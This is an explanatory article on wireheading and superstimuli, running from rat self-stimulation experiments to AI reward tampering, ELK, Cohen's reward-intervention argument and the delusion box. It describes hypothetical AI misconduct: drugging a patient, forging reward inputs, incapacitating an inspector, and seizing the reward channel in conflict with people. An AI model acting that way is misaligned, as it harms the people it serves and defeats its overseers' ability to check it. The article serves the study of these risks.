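# Wireheading and superstimulus: how an agent that mistakes its goal pursues a substitute for it

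## What are wireheading and superstimulus?

Wireheading means raising a measure of success by acting on whatever does the measuring, without achieving the thing it measures. The original case is an animal that presses a lever to send current into its own brain and ignores the food nearby. A superstimulus is an input that draws a stronger response from an evaluator (an animal, a person or a trained computer model) than the real thing the response developed for. Both ideas come from mid-twentieth-century work on animal behaviour. AI researchers took up the idea of wireheading because they train many systems with a reward, a number that should rise when the system does well but can also rise for unrelated reasons.

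### Rats, electrodes and food

James Olds, a psychologist who had just moved to McGill University, found the effect by accident in 1953. He was trying to stimulate a sleep-control area in the midbrain of rats through implanted wires, and one wire missed. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of what followed. The experimenters gave this rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into corner A of a large box, and it kept going back to corner A. They could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a shock for each step in a chosen direction. Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform. There was mash at the end of both arms, and the rat received stimulation halfway down the right one. It learned to run to the halfway point, stopped there, and never reached the mash.

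In the experiment that made the effect famous, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), the rats worked the switch themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press of a lever sent current through the electrode, and for another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. A site counted as rewarding if the rat spent more of its time pressing while the lever was live, and as punishing if it spent less. Many sites were neutral. Stimulation of the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, was very rewarding. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) quotes a rate of 1,920 responses an hour, about one every two seconds.

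*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives a baseline for that number. When the pedal delivered no stimulation, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With stimulation, the rate rose to between 200 and 7,000 presses an hour, depending on where the electrode sat. One animal with a hypothalamic electrode kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Some kinds of stimulation do satiate, though. An animal with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a whole day.

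Olds also found that hungry rats pressed faster than full ones at some sites, and that the rate depended on sex hormones at others. This suggests that the current was reaching circuits that normally respond to food or sex, and so producing the brain's signal for food without any food.

According to The Next Web, no rats died in the original 1950s experiments, and the evidence for self-starvation came later. The introductory site AISafety.info repeats the popular story that the rats pressed the lever until they died. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, carefully tested whether rats would neglect water or food for brain stimulation. Sixteen rats could drink only during a daily half-hour session, in a box with a water lever on one wall and a stimulation lever on the opposite wall. Over four days, eight of them almost entirely neglected the water. When the experimenters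 repeated the test with food, the same eight neglected the food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate, although they would also work for stimulation.

The rats that deprived themselves differed from the others in where the electrode sat. All eight had it in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries much of the brain's reward signals, or in the region where that tract converges; none of the others had it in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz then played each rat's own recorded pattern of stimulation back to it, whatever the rat did, with only the food or water lever working. Intake did not fall, so the stimulation had not dulled hunger or thirst. The self-deprivers had chosen it over food or water, and did so only when they could get it by pressing. A substitute has to be rewarding enough to displace the real goal, and in half of these rats the stimulation was not. Rossi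 and Stutz concede that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the electrode's site from that of the reward's strength.

The human evidence is weaker. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of institutionalised patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* calls the programme controversial. Some of these patients were later given buttons to stimulate their own brains, and they reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming urge to repeat the stimulation. The ethics were bad and the science was poor, so it is hard to rely on these reports.

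One later case is stronger evidence. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At the worst, she used it all day, neglected washing and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

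### Wanting without liking

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) recounts experiments that undermined the obvious explanation for all this, that the current felt good. In the 1980s, most researchers, including Berridge, thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge's group needed a measure of pleasure separate from how hard an animal will work, so they used facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, make characteristic mouth and tongue movements when they taste something sweet, and gape at something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food, yet their faces responded to sugar as before. When researchers electrically stimulated the dopamine system, rats ate eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying the food more.

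Berridge calls the two processes "wanting", an urge to get something that is often triggered by a cue, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. Results in people fit this distinction, as drugs that block dopamine reduce people's reports of wanting more food or cocaine without changing their ratings of the pleasure.

On this view, the electrodes may have caused little pleasure. One piece of evidence is that when experimenters switched them on without any lever, rats would suddenly start eating, drinking or mating, which looks more like a desire starting than one being satisfied. The human cases fit this view less well. Portenoy's patient did report erotic sensations, and Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who described a "morphine like" feeling from his implant. Some electrodes probably cause both wanting and pleasure, and the mixture can change. *Can the incentive-sensitization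 theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, a 2026 review, retells the case of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation first made her euphoric and affectionate towards everyone, and later left her with a persistent shopping addiction. In addiction, wanting grows without a matching growth in liking, but liking doesn't have to fade. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a 2024 review, finds little evidence that liking for a drug usually declines.

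Compulsive pursuit of a signal does not prove that the pursuer enjoys it. We can therefore ask whether a reward drives a program's behaviour without first settling whether the program feels anything.

The Next Web traces the word "wirehead", which still suggests bliss, to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". AI researchers later borrowed it for systems that gain access to their own reward.

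### Tinbergen's eggs

An electrode bypasses the senses, but at about the same time as Olds's work, the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen was producing a comparable error through the senses, using fake eggs. According to The Next Web, birds given a choice between a real egg and a bigger, spottier fake preferred the fake, to the point of neglecting their own offspring. Tinbergen called such objects "supernormal stimuli"; "superstimulus" is the short form.

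One way to understand the result is that the bird follows a rule like "bigger and spottier is better". The rule works well enough among natural eggs, which vary only a little and the largest of which are probably worth sitting on. It has no upper limit because no bird's ancestors ever met an egg the size of a football and suffered for preferring it. The bird's eyes work, and nobody has touched its brain. But the rule responds to something other than what the response is for, so someone who knows the rule can build an object that triggers the response without serving its purpose. Computer search can find inputs that exploit AI models in the same way.

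### A care robot and its score

Suppose a hospital sends a robot home with a patient recovering from a broken hip. Every evening she taps a number from 0 to 10 on a tablet to report how well she feels, and a program divides the number by ten and sends the result to the robot as that day's reward.

The robot is the *agent*, the thing that chooses actions. Its *observations* are the information that reaches it, here the tablet's message and some camera images. The *reward signal* is the number between 0 and 1 that its training pushes it to increase, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. The hospital's *intended goal* is for the patient to recover and be well. Her answer on the tablet is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that goal. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible state of the world according to how good it is. The hospital's utility function,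 if anyone could write it down, would depend on the patient's actual condition.

The arrangement is easy to put in symbols, here a simplified form of the model that Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, use. On day t the world is in a state s_t. The robot receives an observation o_t, which depends on s_t, and a reward r_t = R(o_t). It does best by choosing the actions that maximise the expected value of

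γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + γ_3 r_3 + …

where the weights γ shrink for more distant days. The hospital cares about u(s_t), and it wrote R in the hope that R(o_t) would be high when u(s_t) is high. But u does not appear in the sum. The patient's condition counts only through its effect on o_t, and anything else that raises R(o_t) counts just as much.

Her hip affects the reward through several steps. Its condition affects how she feels, which affects the number she taps on the tablet. The tablet sends that number to the program, which converts it into a reward. A robot whose only goal was reward could interfere with any of these steps.

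| What the robot does | What it leaves alone | Name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops the painful hip exercises, so she has pleasant days and a stiff joint | Her judgement, the tablet, the program | Specification gaming |
| Puts a euphoric drug in her tea, so she sincerely taps 10 | The tablet, the program | Wireheading others |
| Taps 10 itself while she sleeps | Her judgement, the program | Input tampering |
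| Rewrites the program so that every answer counts as 10 | Her judgement, the tablet | Reward-function tampering |

With the exercises gone she really does feel better, and she reports it truthfully; the hospital asked the wrong question. Under the drug her report is sincere too, but the robot has altered the person who makes it. The last two rows are both forms of *reward tampering*, improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and they work even if she feels dreadful. (Theorists study input tampering in its purest form with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them.)

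How the reward is produced determines which link an agent has reason to attack. Majha and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that an agent has a reason to falsify its observations only if the reward depends on them. If a nurse examined the patient and typed in the reward by hand, the robot would gain nothing by covering its camera. It would still gain by changing the number afterwards or by manipulating the nurse.

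### What counts as wireheading

Writers have used "wireheading" for anything from a single kind of tampering to every row of that table. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it in one of the narrowest senses, for an agent interfering directly with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm. The robot would do this by storing a 1 in the memory cell that holds the day's reward, without touching the tablet or the program. The post groups this with input tampering and reward-function tampering as ways of not caring about the real world, and describes specification gaming as caring about the real world in the wrong way.

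Majha and colleagues say an AI system wireheads if it corrupts its own internal structure to get maximal reward without solving the designer's problem. They conjecture that the only other kind of misalignment is specification gaming. The drugged tea fits this scheme poorly because the patient is not part of the robot. AISafety.info uses the word both for an AI that wireheads itself and for an AI that is told to make people happy and fills them with heroin. The Next Web applies it even more broadly, to a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling forever to collect items, without finishing the course.

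Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) is probably the most useful attempt to settle what counts as wireheading. Its example is an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who decide what goes into the counter, takes control of all the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Armstrong does not count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide as wireheading, because that really does raise the pressure, even though it would be a catastrophe nobody wanted.

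Based on these cases, an agent is wireheading if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then no longer measures the goal. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. Whether an agent is wireheading therefore depends on what somebody wanted. If the designers cared only about a high score, an agent that seized the scoreboard would not be wireheading, because it would be doing what they wanted.

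Armstrong contrasts this with a broader definition, on which wireheading is any divergence between a true utility and a substitute utility that the agent calculates from its model of reality. The carbon dioxide case fits this definition, since the agent's model only has to leave out what the air is made of. The objection to the definition is that it is nearly as general as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Schools that teach to the test fall under Goodhart's law, but they are not wireheading, because they mostly drill pupils in skills and facts, as teachers would anyway, and nobody has seized control of the exam. Armstrong does accept that every case of wireheading is a Goodhart failure.

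The narrower definition is vague. Building domes around the barometers is a clear case of wireheading, but if the domes grow until they merge into one over the whole planet, building them becomes an odd way of doing the job, and there is no obvious point where this changes. Armstrong grants this, and thinks the CoastRunners boat is probably not wireheading, because going round and hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. The same loop in a rich city-building game would look much more like wireheading. One reader replied that the dome problem is less serious than it looks, because no reasonably simple goal would make an AI build medium-sized domes, so real systems may either clearly be wireheading or clearly not be.

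Another reader asked why the distinction matters if the solution is always a reward function that matches the real goal. A third replied that the solutions might differ, as they seem to in the care robot example. The hospital could deal with the dropped exercises by changing the question on the tablet to "Can you climb the stairs?", but that wouldn't help if the robot answered the question itself.

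From here on, "wireheading" has Armstrong's sense, and a person's mind counts as part of the channel when that person's judgement does the measuring. Drugging the patient, tapping the tablet and editing the program are therefore all wireheading, while dropping her exercises is specification gaming. Overwriting the stored reward is grouped with reward-function tampering, because it has the same effect as a rule that always returns 1. Superstimuli do not have their own row. Suppose the robot finds a tone of voice so soothing that she taps 10 every evening, whatever state her hip is in. It has not drugged her or touched the tablet, and her judgement is working in its usual way on an unusual input, much like the bird's. Whether this is wireheading or specification gaming depends on how much her approval still depends on anything that would ordinarily justify it, and people can reasonably disagree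 about some cases.

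## Why might an agent learn the wrong goal from correct feedback?

Suppose the patient reports her condition accurately throughout the care robot's training. The goals "make her better" and "make the tablet send a high number" fit her reports equally well, so the robot can learn to pursue the number even though the feedback contained no errors.

Several things always happened together, and the robot has to work out which of them the feedback was about. More feedback of the same kind does not help, and an agent that runs its own tests may end up further from the intended goal than one that only watches.

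### The strawberry and the button

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. In his example, two people teach an AI what a strawberry is so that it can put one on a pedestal in front of its webcam. User1 places objects on the pedestal, some of them strawberries. User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there, which labels the scene as a positive example. After training, the AI can put objects on the pedestal itself.

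The label reaches the AI through a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges that it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The teachers care about whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, but the label comes from a button that User2 presses when she thinks she sees one. Several concepts sort the training scenes correctly: strawberries, objects from strawberry farms, objects that make User2 think she sees a strawberry, and any events that end with the button going down. The differences show only when the AI starts acting. If it learned "whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry", it could use a convincing plastic strawberry. If it learned "whatever makes the button go down", it could build a robot to press the button. If the AI checked either plan against the label, the label would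 be positive. The teachers could give a User3 a button to override the label for fakes, but that only adds another step between the strawberry and the label, and the AI could fool or bypass User3 too.

An *environmental goal*, such as a goal about the fruit, concerns the state of the world that causes the AI's perceptions. A *sensory goal* concerns the perceptions themselves. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains that the AI never has direct access to the strawberry, only to a pattern of pixels. The teachers mean "one of the causes of these pixels is a strawberry", but the AI may learn "these pixels are a strawberry", which it can satisfy by holding a photograph of a strawberry in front of the webcam. A goal about the button or User2's opinion falls between the two kinds. It is not purely sensory, because both are out in the world, but it is still not the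 goal the teachers wanted.

Yudkowsky's main claim is that later concepts in the causal chain predict the labels at least as well as earlier ones. A strawberry can affect the button only through User2, so a complete account of what moves the button already includes the effect of strawberries. But User2 can also hit the button for reasons unrelated to strawberries. In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel on the control-room floor and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. If a few convincing fakes get into the training scenes, the best predictor of the labels will include a model of what fools people.

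### A thousand labels

Bayes' rule shows how much a few mistakes can matter. Take 1,000 labels, ten of them mistakes, and two hypotheses about what the labels track. According to "strawberry", a label is positive when there is a strawberry on the pedestal, apart from occasional random errors. According to "button", a label is positive when something makes User2's finger go down, and the agent understands User2 well enough to predict all ten mistakes. The rule is

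odds of "button" after = odds of "button" before × P(labels | "button") / P(labels | "strawberry")

Since "button" predicts every label, it gives the whole set a probability of 1. "Strawberry" needs an error rate, and the most favourable one is 1 per cent, because ten labels in 1,000 are wrong. Its probability for the set is then

0.01^10 × 0.99^990 ≈ 4.8 × 10^−25

and the ratio is about 2 × 10^24. An agent that started out considering "strawberry" a million billion times likelier than "button" would finish by considering "button" about two billion times likelier. Only a prior preference of more than about 2 × 10^24 to 1 would survive.

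"Button" gains an advantage only if the mistakes are predictable. The predictions don't have to be exact. "Button" still does very well if it narrows the mistakes down to twenty risky moments, such as those with a peel on the floor, and gives each an even chance of a mistake.

| The 1,000 labels | P(labels \| "strawberry") | P(labels \| "button") | Shift in the odds towards "button" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
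| Ten mistakes, all predictable | 4.8 × 10^−25 | 1 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Ten mistakes among twenty risky moments | 4.8 × 10^−25 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Ten mistakes, none predictable | 4.8 × 10^−25 | 4.8 × 10^−25 | None |
| No mistakes | 1 | 1 | None |

A factor of 2 × 10^24 is about 81 bits (81 doublings). One common way to set priors is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit it takes to write down. Under that prior, the ten mistakes offset 81 extra bits, or roughly ten characters of text, which is too short to write a model of User2's psychology from scratch. An AI that knows about fruit and little else should therefore stay with "strawberry" after these labels. An AI that already has a detailed model of people, because it needs one for other work, only has to add a reference to it, which could easily take fewer than 81 bits. Yudkowsky therefore warns that the problem may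 first appear when an AI becomes capable enough to understand its teachers, after a development phase in which it understood only strawberries. Another thousand labels with the same rate of predictable mistakes would add another 81 bits of evidence.

The calculation slightly understates how well "strawberry" can explain the labels, because it treats every mistake as noise. An agent could instead believe that the goal is a strawberry and that User2 presses the button when she sees one or when she slips, much as a pupil might realise that an answer sheet has misprints. This explanation predicts all 1,000 labels as well as "button" does and uses the same model of the control room. The two differ only in which link of the chain the agent takes as its goal, and the labels carry no information about that. So the mistakes lead the agent to the wrong goal when the training method adopts whichever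 single concept best matches the labels, as an ordinary classifier does.

The last row of the table shows the case where feedback is correct. Each hypothesis gives every label a probability of 1, so no number of labels changes the agent's initial odds. As long as the agent only watches, it cannot use error-free data to determine whether the goal is a strawberry or the press of a button, and its choice between them depends on the preference it had beforehand.

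### Perfect feedback

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which lists the strawberry article among its forerunners, applies the problem to an AI that answers questions. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to them. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to account for the tampering to get the video right, so the developers add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

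The developers can train the reporter only where they know the answer, so they use simple scenes and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, but two quite different reporters would score perfectly in training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls one "direct translation": it puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Both answer correctly in the simple scenes, where the person is always right, but when the camera shows a false picture of a diamond, the human simulator says the diamond is there.

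More cameras, or an inspector who visits the vault, would catch some tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on these checks, because a capable enough system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. The inspector is in the same position as User3.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. Their simplest example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers ask it whether the sun was shining, which neither they nor the AI can observe. The developers can base the reward only on what they can observe, so a causal diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. One agent could give its best estimate of the sunshine, and another could give the answer that the evaluation process will mark as correct. If every evaluation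 in training is correct, both receive full reward.

The theorem applies to any training method that looks only at behaviour and has no preference between agents that perform optimally under every change of circumstances. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The method therefore can't guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine an agent's internal workings or favour honest agents.

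*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that an agent cannot do well in the worst case if it makes no assumption about how its reward might be corrupted. In the paper's example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward could be an error, so perhaps the robot should bake cakes instead. But the reward for cakes could be the error and the one for showers genuine. If any kind of corruption is possible, observed reward carries no information about true reward. The result is unsurprising, but it means that any agent that learns the right goal from reward has relied on some assumption that the reward did not supply.

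### When the agent can do more

Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a toy problem in which plain trial and error, like the inference discussed above, would lead an agent to the wrong goal. The designers want one apricot on a plate, and a person watching the room presses a reward button when they see it there. The page marks the problem as untested.

The state of the room at time t is a list of numbers E_1, E_2, …, E_n, and E_1 is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated observation S, which stands for the camera image, and a simple reward R. It outputs an action A. During training the designers hold A within narrow limits, for instance by clipping each of its numbers to between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits the agent can affect only E_1 to E_m. The remaining variables stay at zero, and while they do,

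R = E_1

so the reward is exactly right. Then the designers lift the limits. Some non-zero values of the remaining variables also produce reward without any apricot, and more easily.

Let E_5 be 1 when something has bridged the wire behind the reward button, which takes an action larger than 0.5. In training, the agent learns to fetch apricots because nothing else it can do earns reward. Fetching an apricot takes ten steps, whereas a bridged wire gives a reward at every step, so the agent earns ten times as much once it can reach the wire. If it keeps learning from reward, we would expect it to stop fetching apricots. The designers never gave a wrong reward in training, but their reward tracked apricots only because the agent was too weak to get it any other way.

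A test like this can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose one part of the observation, S_1, always matches E_1 because the test's designers gave the agent no way to interfere with it. An agent that learned to pursue S_1 would keep fetching apricots and appear to care about them. With a wider range of actions, it could instead put a television screen in front of the camera.

### The box and the camera

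The apricot agent comes across the wire only when its range of action happens to widen. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one. In their thought experiment, the designers already have a good measure, a magic box whose screen correctly shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

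In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains that the magic box is meant to rule out bad reward design as the source of the problem. The CoastRunners boat that circled for points suggests that designers get into trouble by rewarding the wrong thing, and could avoid it by thinking harder. With the magic box, they have rewarded the right thing, but any reward still has to reach the agent by some physical route.

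Call the number on the box b and the number in front of the camera c. The agent can explain its past rewards with either of two models:

- The *distal model*: reward = b. ("Distal" means far from the agent.)
- The *proximal model*: reward = c. ("Proximal" means close to it.)

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, b and c have always been equal, and both models fit the past perfectly. An agent that settled on the distal model would try to make the world better. Suppose the agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model.

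Every experiment of this kind has the same result. The program computes the reward from the image, so the reward follows c whenever b and c differ. The same problem arises with links closer to the agent than the camera. If the agent changed the signal in the wire behind the camera, the reward would follow the wire. Yudkowsky had noticed this problem in the strawberry example. An AI that wonders whether it should aim at strawberries or at the button can press the button with no strawberry in sight, and the label will still come back positive, because the test interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry the answer. Cohen and colleagues state the general result as the agent's inability to "disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute that.

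Their argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out with an enormous preference for the distal model over the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
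5. If an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, and no theoretical argument rules out its taking control of its reward, it can probably do so.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent runs the experiment and adopts the proximal model. Cohen and colleagues then infer from assumptions 5 and 6 that the agent will come into conflict with people over resources. Cohen treats the assumptions as places where the argument can fail, and has designed an agent that violates assumption 2.

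### Are goals about the world simpler?

Since correct feedback does not change the odds, a strong enough initial preference for goals about the world would solve the problem. Such a preference is an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. It is reasonable to hope that an agent would have this bias, because "there is a strawberry" seems much simpler than "User2's visual system has caused her finger to go down".

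Cohen agrees that the bias can be strong enough, and gives the example of a chess program. The program can represent its distal model as "I get reward for winning at chess". Its proximal model would have to add that there is a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and evaluates the result. A program that has only observed chessboards would be right to ignore this possibility.

The advantage shrinks as the agent's range of tasks widens. An agent that does economically useful work in the world has to understand cameras, computers and people anyway, so "reward is the number the camera sees" takes hardly more information to represent than "reward is the number on the box". As with the 81 bits, the part of the proximal model that takes the most information to represent is knowledge the agent needs for its job.

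Developers might try to teach the agent this bias by holding pieces of paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the proximal model still fits the feedback after a small amendment, "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". But each amendment makes the model more complicated, and Cohen is interested in whether enough of them could make an agent disregard it altogether. Yudkowsky sees a difficulty with forbidding the wrong concept outright. If an algorithm is forbidden to use its model of User2, it may instead rely on a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to a description of what fools User2.

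A preference for simplicity might even favour the wrong goal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a case where simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the AI's own knowledge. This could happen if the AI understands the world in terms very unlike ours and translation therefore takes a lot of work. The human simulator would then be simpler and faster than the translator, even if someone had deliberately scrambled it to make it hard to detect.

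So the third assumption seems safe to reject for a chess program and hard to reject for a general assistant. Nobody has measured the size of the bias in the cases between. Cohen says the assumption can hold for one agent and fail for another, or fail for the same agent in a different setting.

### Is the experiment worth it?

An agent that plans well will run the experiment only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose it earns 0.6 a step by improving the world, and would earn 1 a step by controlling the camera's view, if the proximal model is right. The test costs one unit of reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability p and has T steps left, testing pays when

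p × 0.4 × T > 1

At p = 1 per cent, the agent should test if it has more than 250 steps left. With only five steps left, the expected gain is 0.02, so it should not test. If p were one in a billion, it would need more than 2.5 billion steps. Whether to test therefore depends on both the agent's initial preference and the length of its plans, and an agent that plans far enough ahead should check even a small suspicion.

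The one unit that the agent gives up to run the test is the doubtful number here. A chess program could hardly run the test at all, because it can only move chess pieces. An agent in the real world has many more options, but people who see it cover its camera may object and switch it off. Cohen expects that a brilliant agent would usually find a test that requires little sacrifice, and thinks that fairly ordinary research progress would produce agents that see the value of such a test.

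The agent may also see the reward differ from the number on the box without running an experiment. A visitor might walk in front of the camera, or the program might misread a 3 as an 8. A long enough period of ordinary operation would probably include some accidents like these, so discouraging experiments delays the discovery but does not rule it out.

### Does training work like this?

All of this describes a learner that compares explicit hypotheses about its reward, but most training does not obviously produce one. The training algorithm adjusts a network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, which does not require the network to have a concept of reward. Cohen's interviewer raised this objection, citing Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Similarly, a breeder can choose the best performer from each litter of dogs without any of the dogs learning that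 they are being selected.

Cohen answers mainly with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points and the remaining rounds earning them. It therefore has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that learned to aim for replies like "perfect, that's great". The chatbot may have no notion of reward, but those replies reach it through a microphone or a keyboard, where it could produce them itself.

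Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen says that a program believes reward comes from winning at chess, while an opponent would say that it wants to win at chess, and Cohen accepts that these descriptions are equivalent. They disagree in substance about whether an agent could become far better than any person at collecting reward, across many kinds of task, without trying to collect it. Cohen thinks it could not, but concedes that it clearly could on one narrow task. The argument applies only to agents that keep learning what their goal is while they work.

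Trained systems also sometimes settle on a goal that is neither the intended one nor the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Cohen regards errors like the running agent's as a failure of open-mindedness that limits how capable such an agent can become. An agent that still received its reward would try one goal, see the result and correct itself, but in some of the experiments the agent no longer saw any reward. Cohen's argument works less well for a system that learns nothing after its release, because it will keep whichever goal its training left it with.

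Human evolution seems to be another counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people have actually lived. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved in response to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, test its agent there and adjust it in advance. This is a prediction about future algorithms, so the argument is stronger for them than for the systems people have trained so far.

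A more practical objection is that people can now tell a language model in plain English what they want. In the interview, Cohen saw no clear way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions according to what the sentence means, though he allowed that there might be one. Language models do follow instructions, but developers train them to do so partly by scoring their answers. That still leaves open whether a model has learned to do what the instruction means or what the grader will mark as correct.

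Højmark and colleagues faced this ambiguity in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act identically. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. The tendency to follow the grader grew across versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. These models did not need an experiment, such as putting paper in front of a camera, to learn what the grader rewarded, because the documents had told them.

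## What would an agent do if it could control its own senses?

An agent that knows where its reward comes from can wirehead only if it also has a way to interfere. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined four agents, each with a different goal and complete control over what it perceives, and concluded that three of them would deceive themselves. People who accept this conclusion disagree about whether a self-deceived agent would be dangerous or would stop doing anything.

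### The delusion box

All four agents are versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter ones a higher prior probability, and drops any that its experience contradicts. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value across the remaining programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because it finds the best strategy for whatever goal it has. If it does something its designers dislike, poor planning can't be the cause.

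As with the care robot, the agent receives an observation o_t at each step t and maximises a weighted sum of expected future scores, but here the utility function scores its whole history so far. Ring and Orseau put the delusion box between the world and the agent's senses. If the world sends out the observation e_t, the agent receives

o_t = d_t(e_t)

where d_t is a program that the agent writes. Each action therefore has two parts: the program for the box, and an ordinary action that affects the world. At first the box just copies its input, so the agent sees what is there. The care robot could replace the copying program with "whatever the tablet sends, show me a 10". Nothing outside the box can read the program.

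The agent doesn't know at the start that it has a box. It assigns a probability, P(DB), to having one, and this probability rises as it explores. Ring and Orseau assume that P(DB) gets high enough for their arguments to hold, so they say little about how hard the box would be to find.

The agents differ only in how they score a history and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What counts as success | What it would make the box show |
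| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-maximising | A high reward number, which arrives as part of the observation | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that mark the goal as reached, the sooner the better | Those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Guessing the next observation correctly | Something monotonous, such as endless zeros |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date | Nothing for long, because it wants to see the real world |

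### When is the box worth using?

Write P for P(DB), and r̄ for the average reward that the reward-maximiser expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Suppose it programs the box to show a reward of 1. It gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so this plan is worth at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so that plan is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is certainly better when

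P > P × r̄ + (1 − P)

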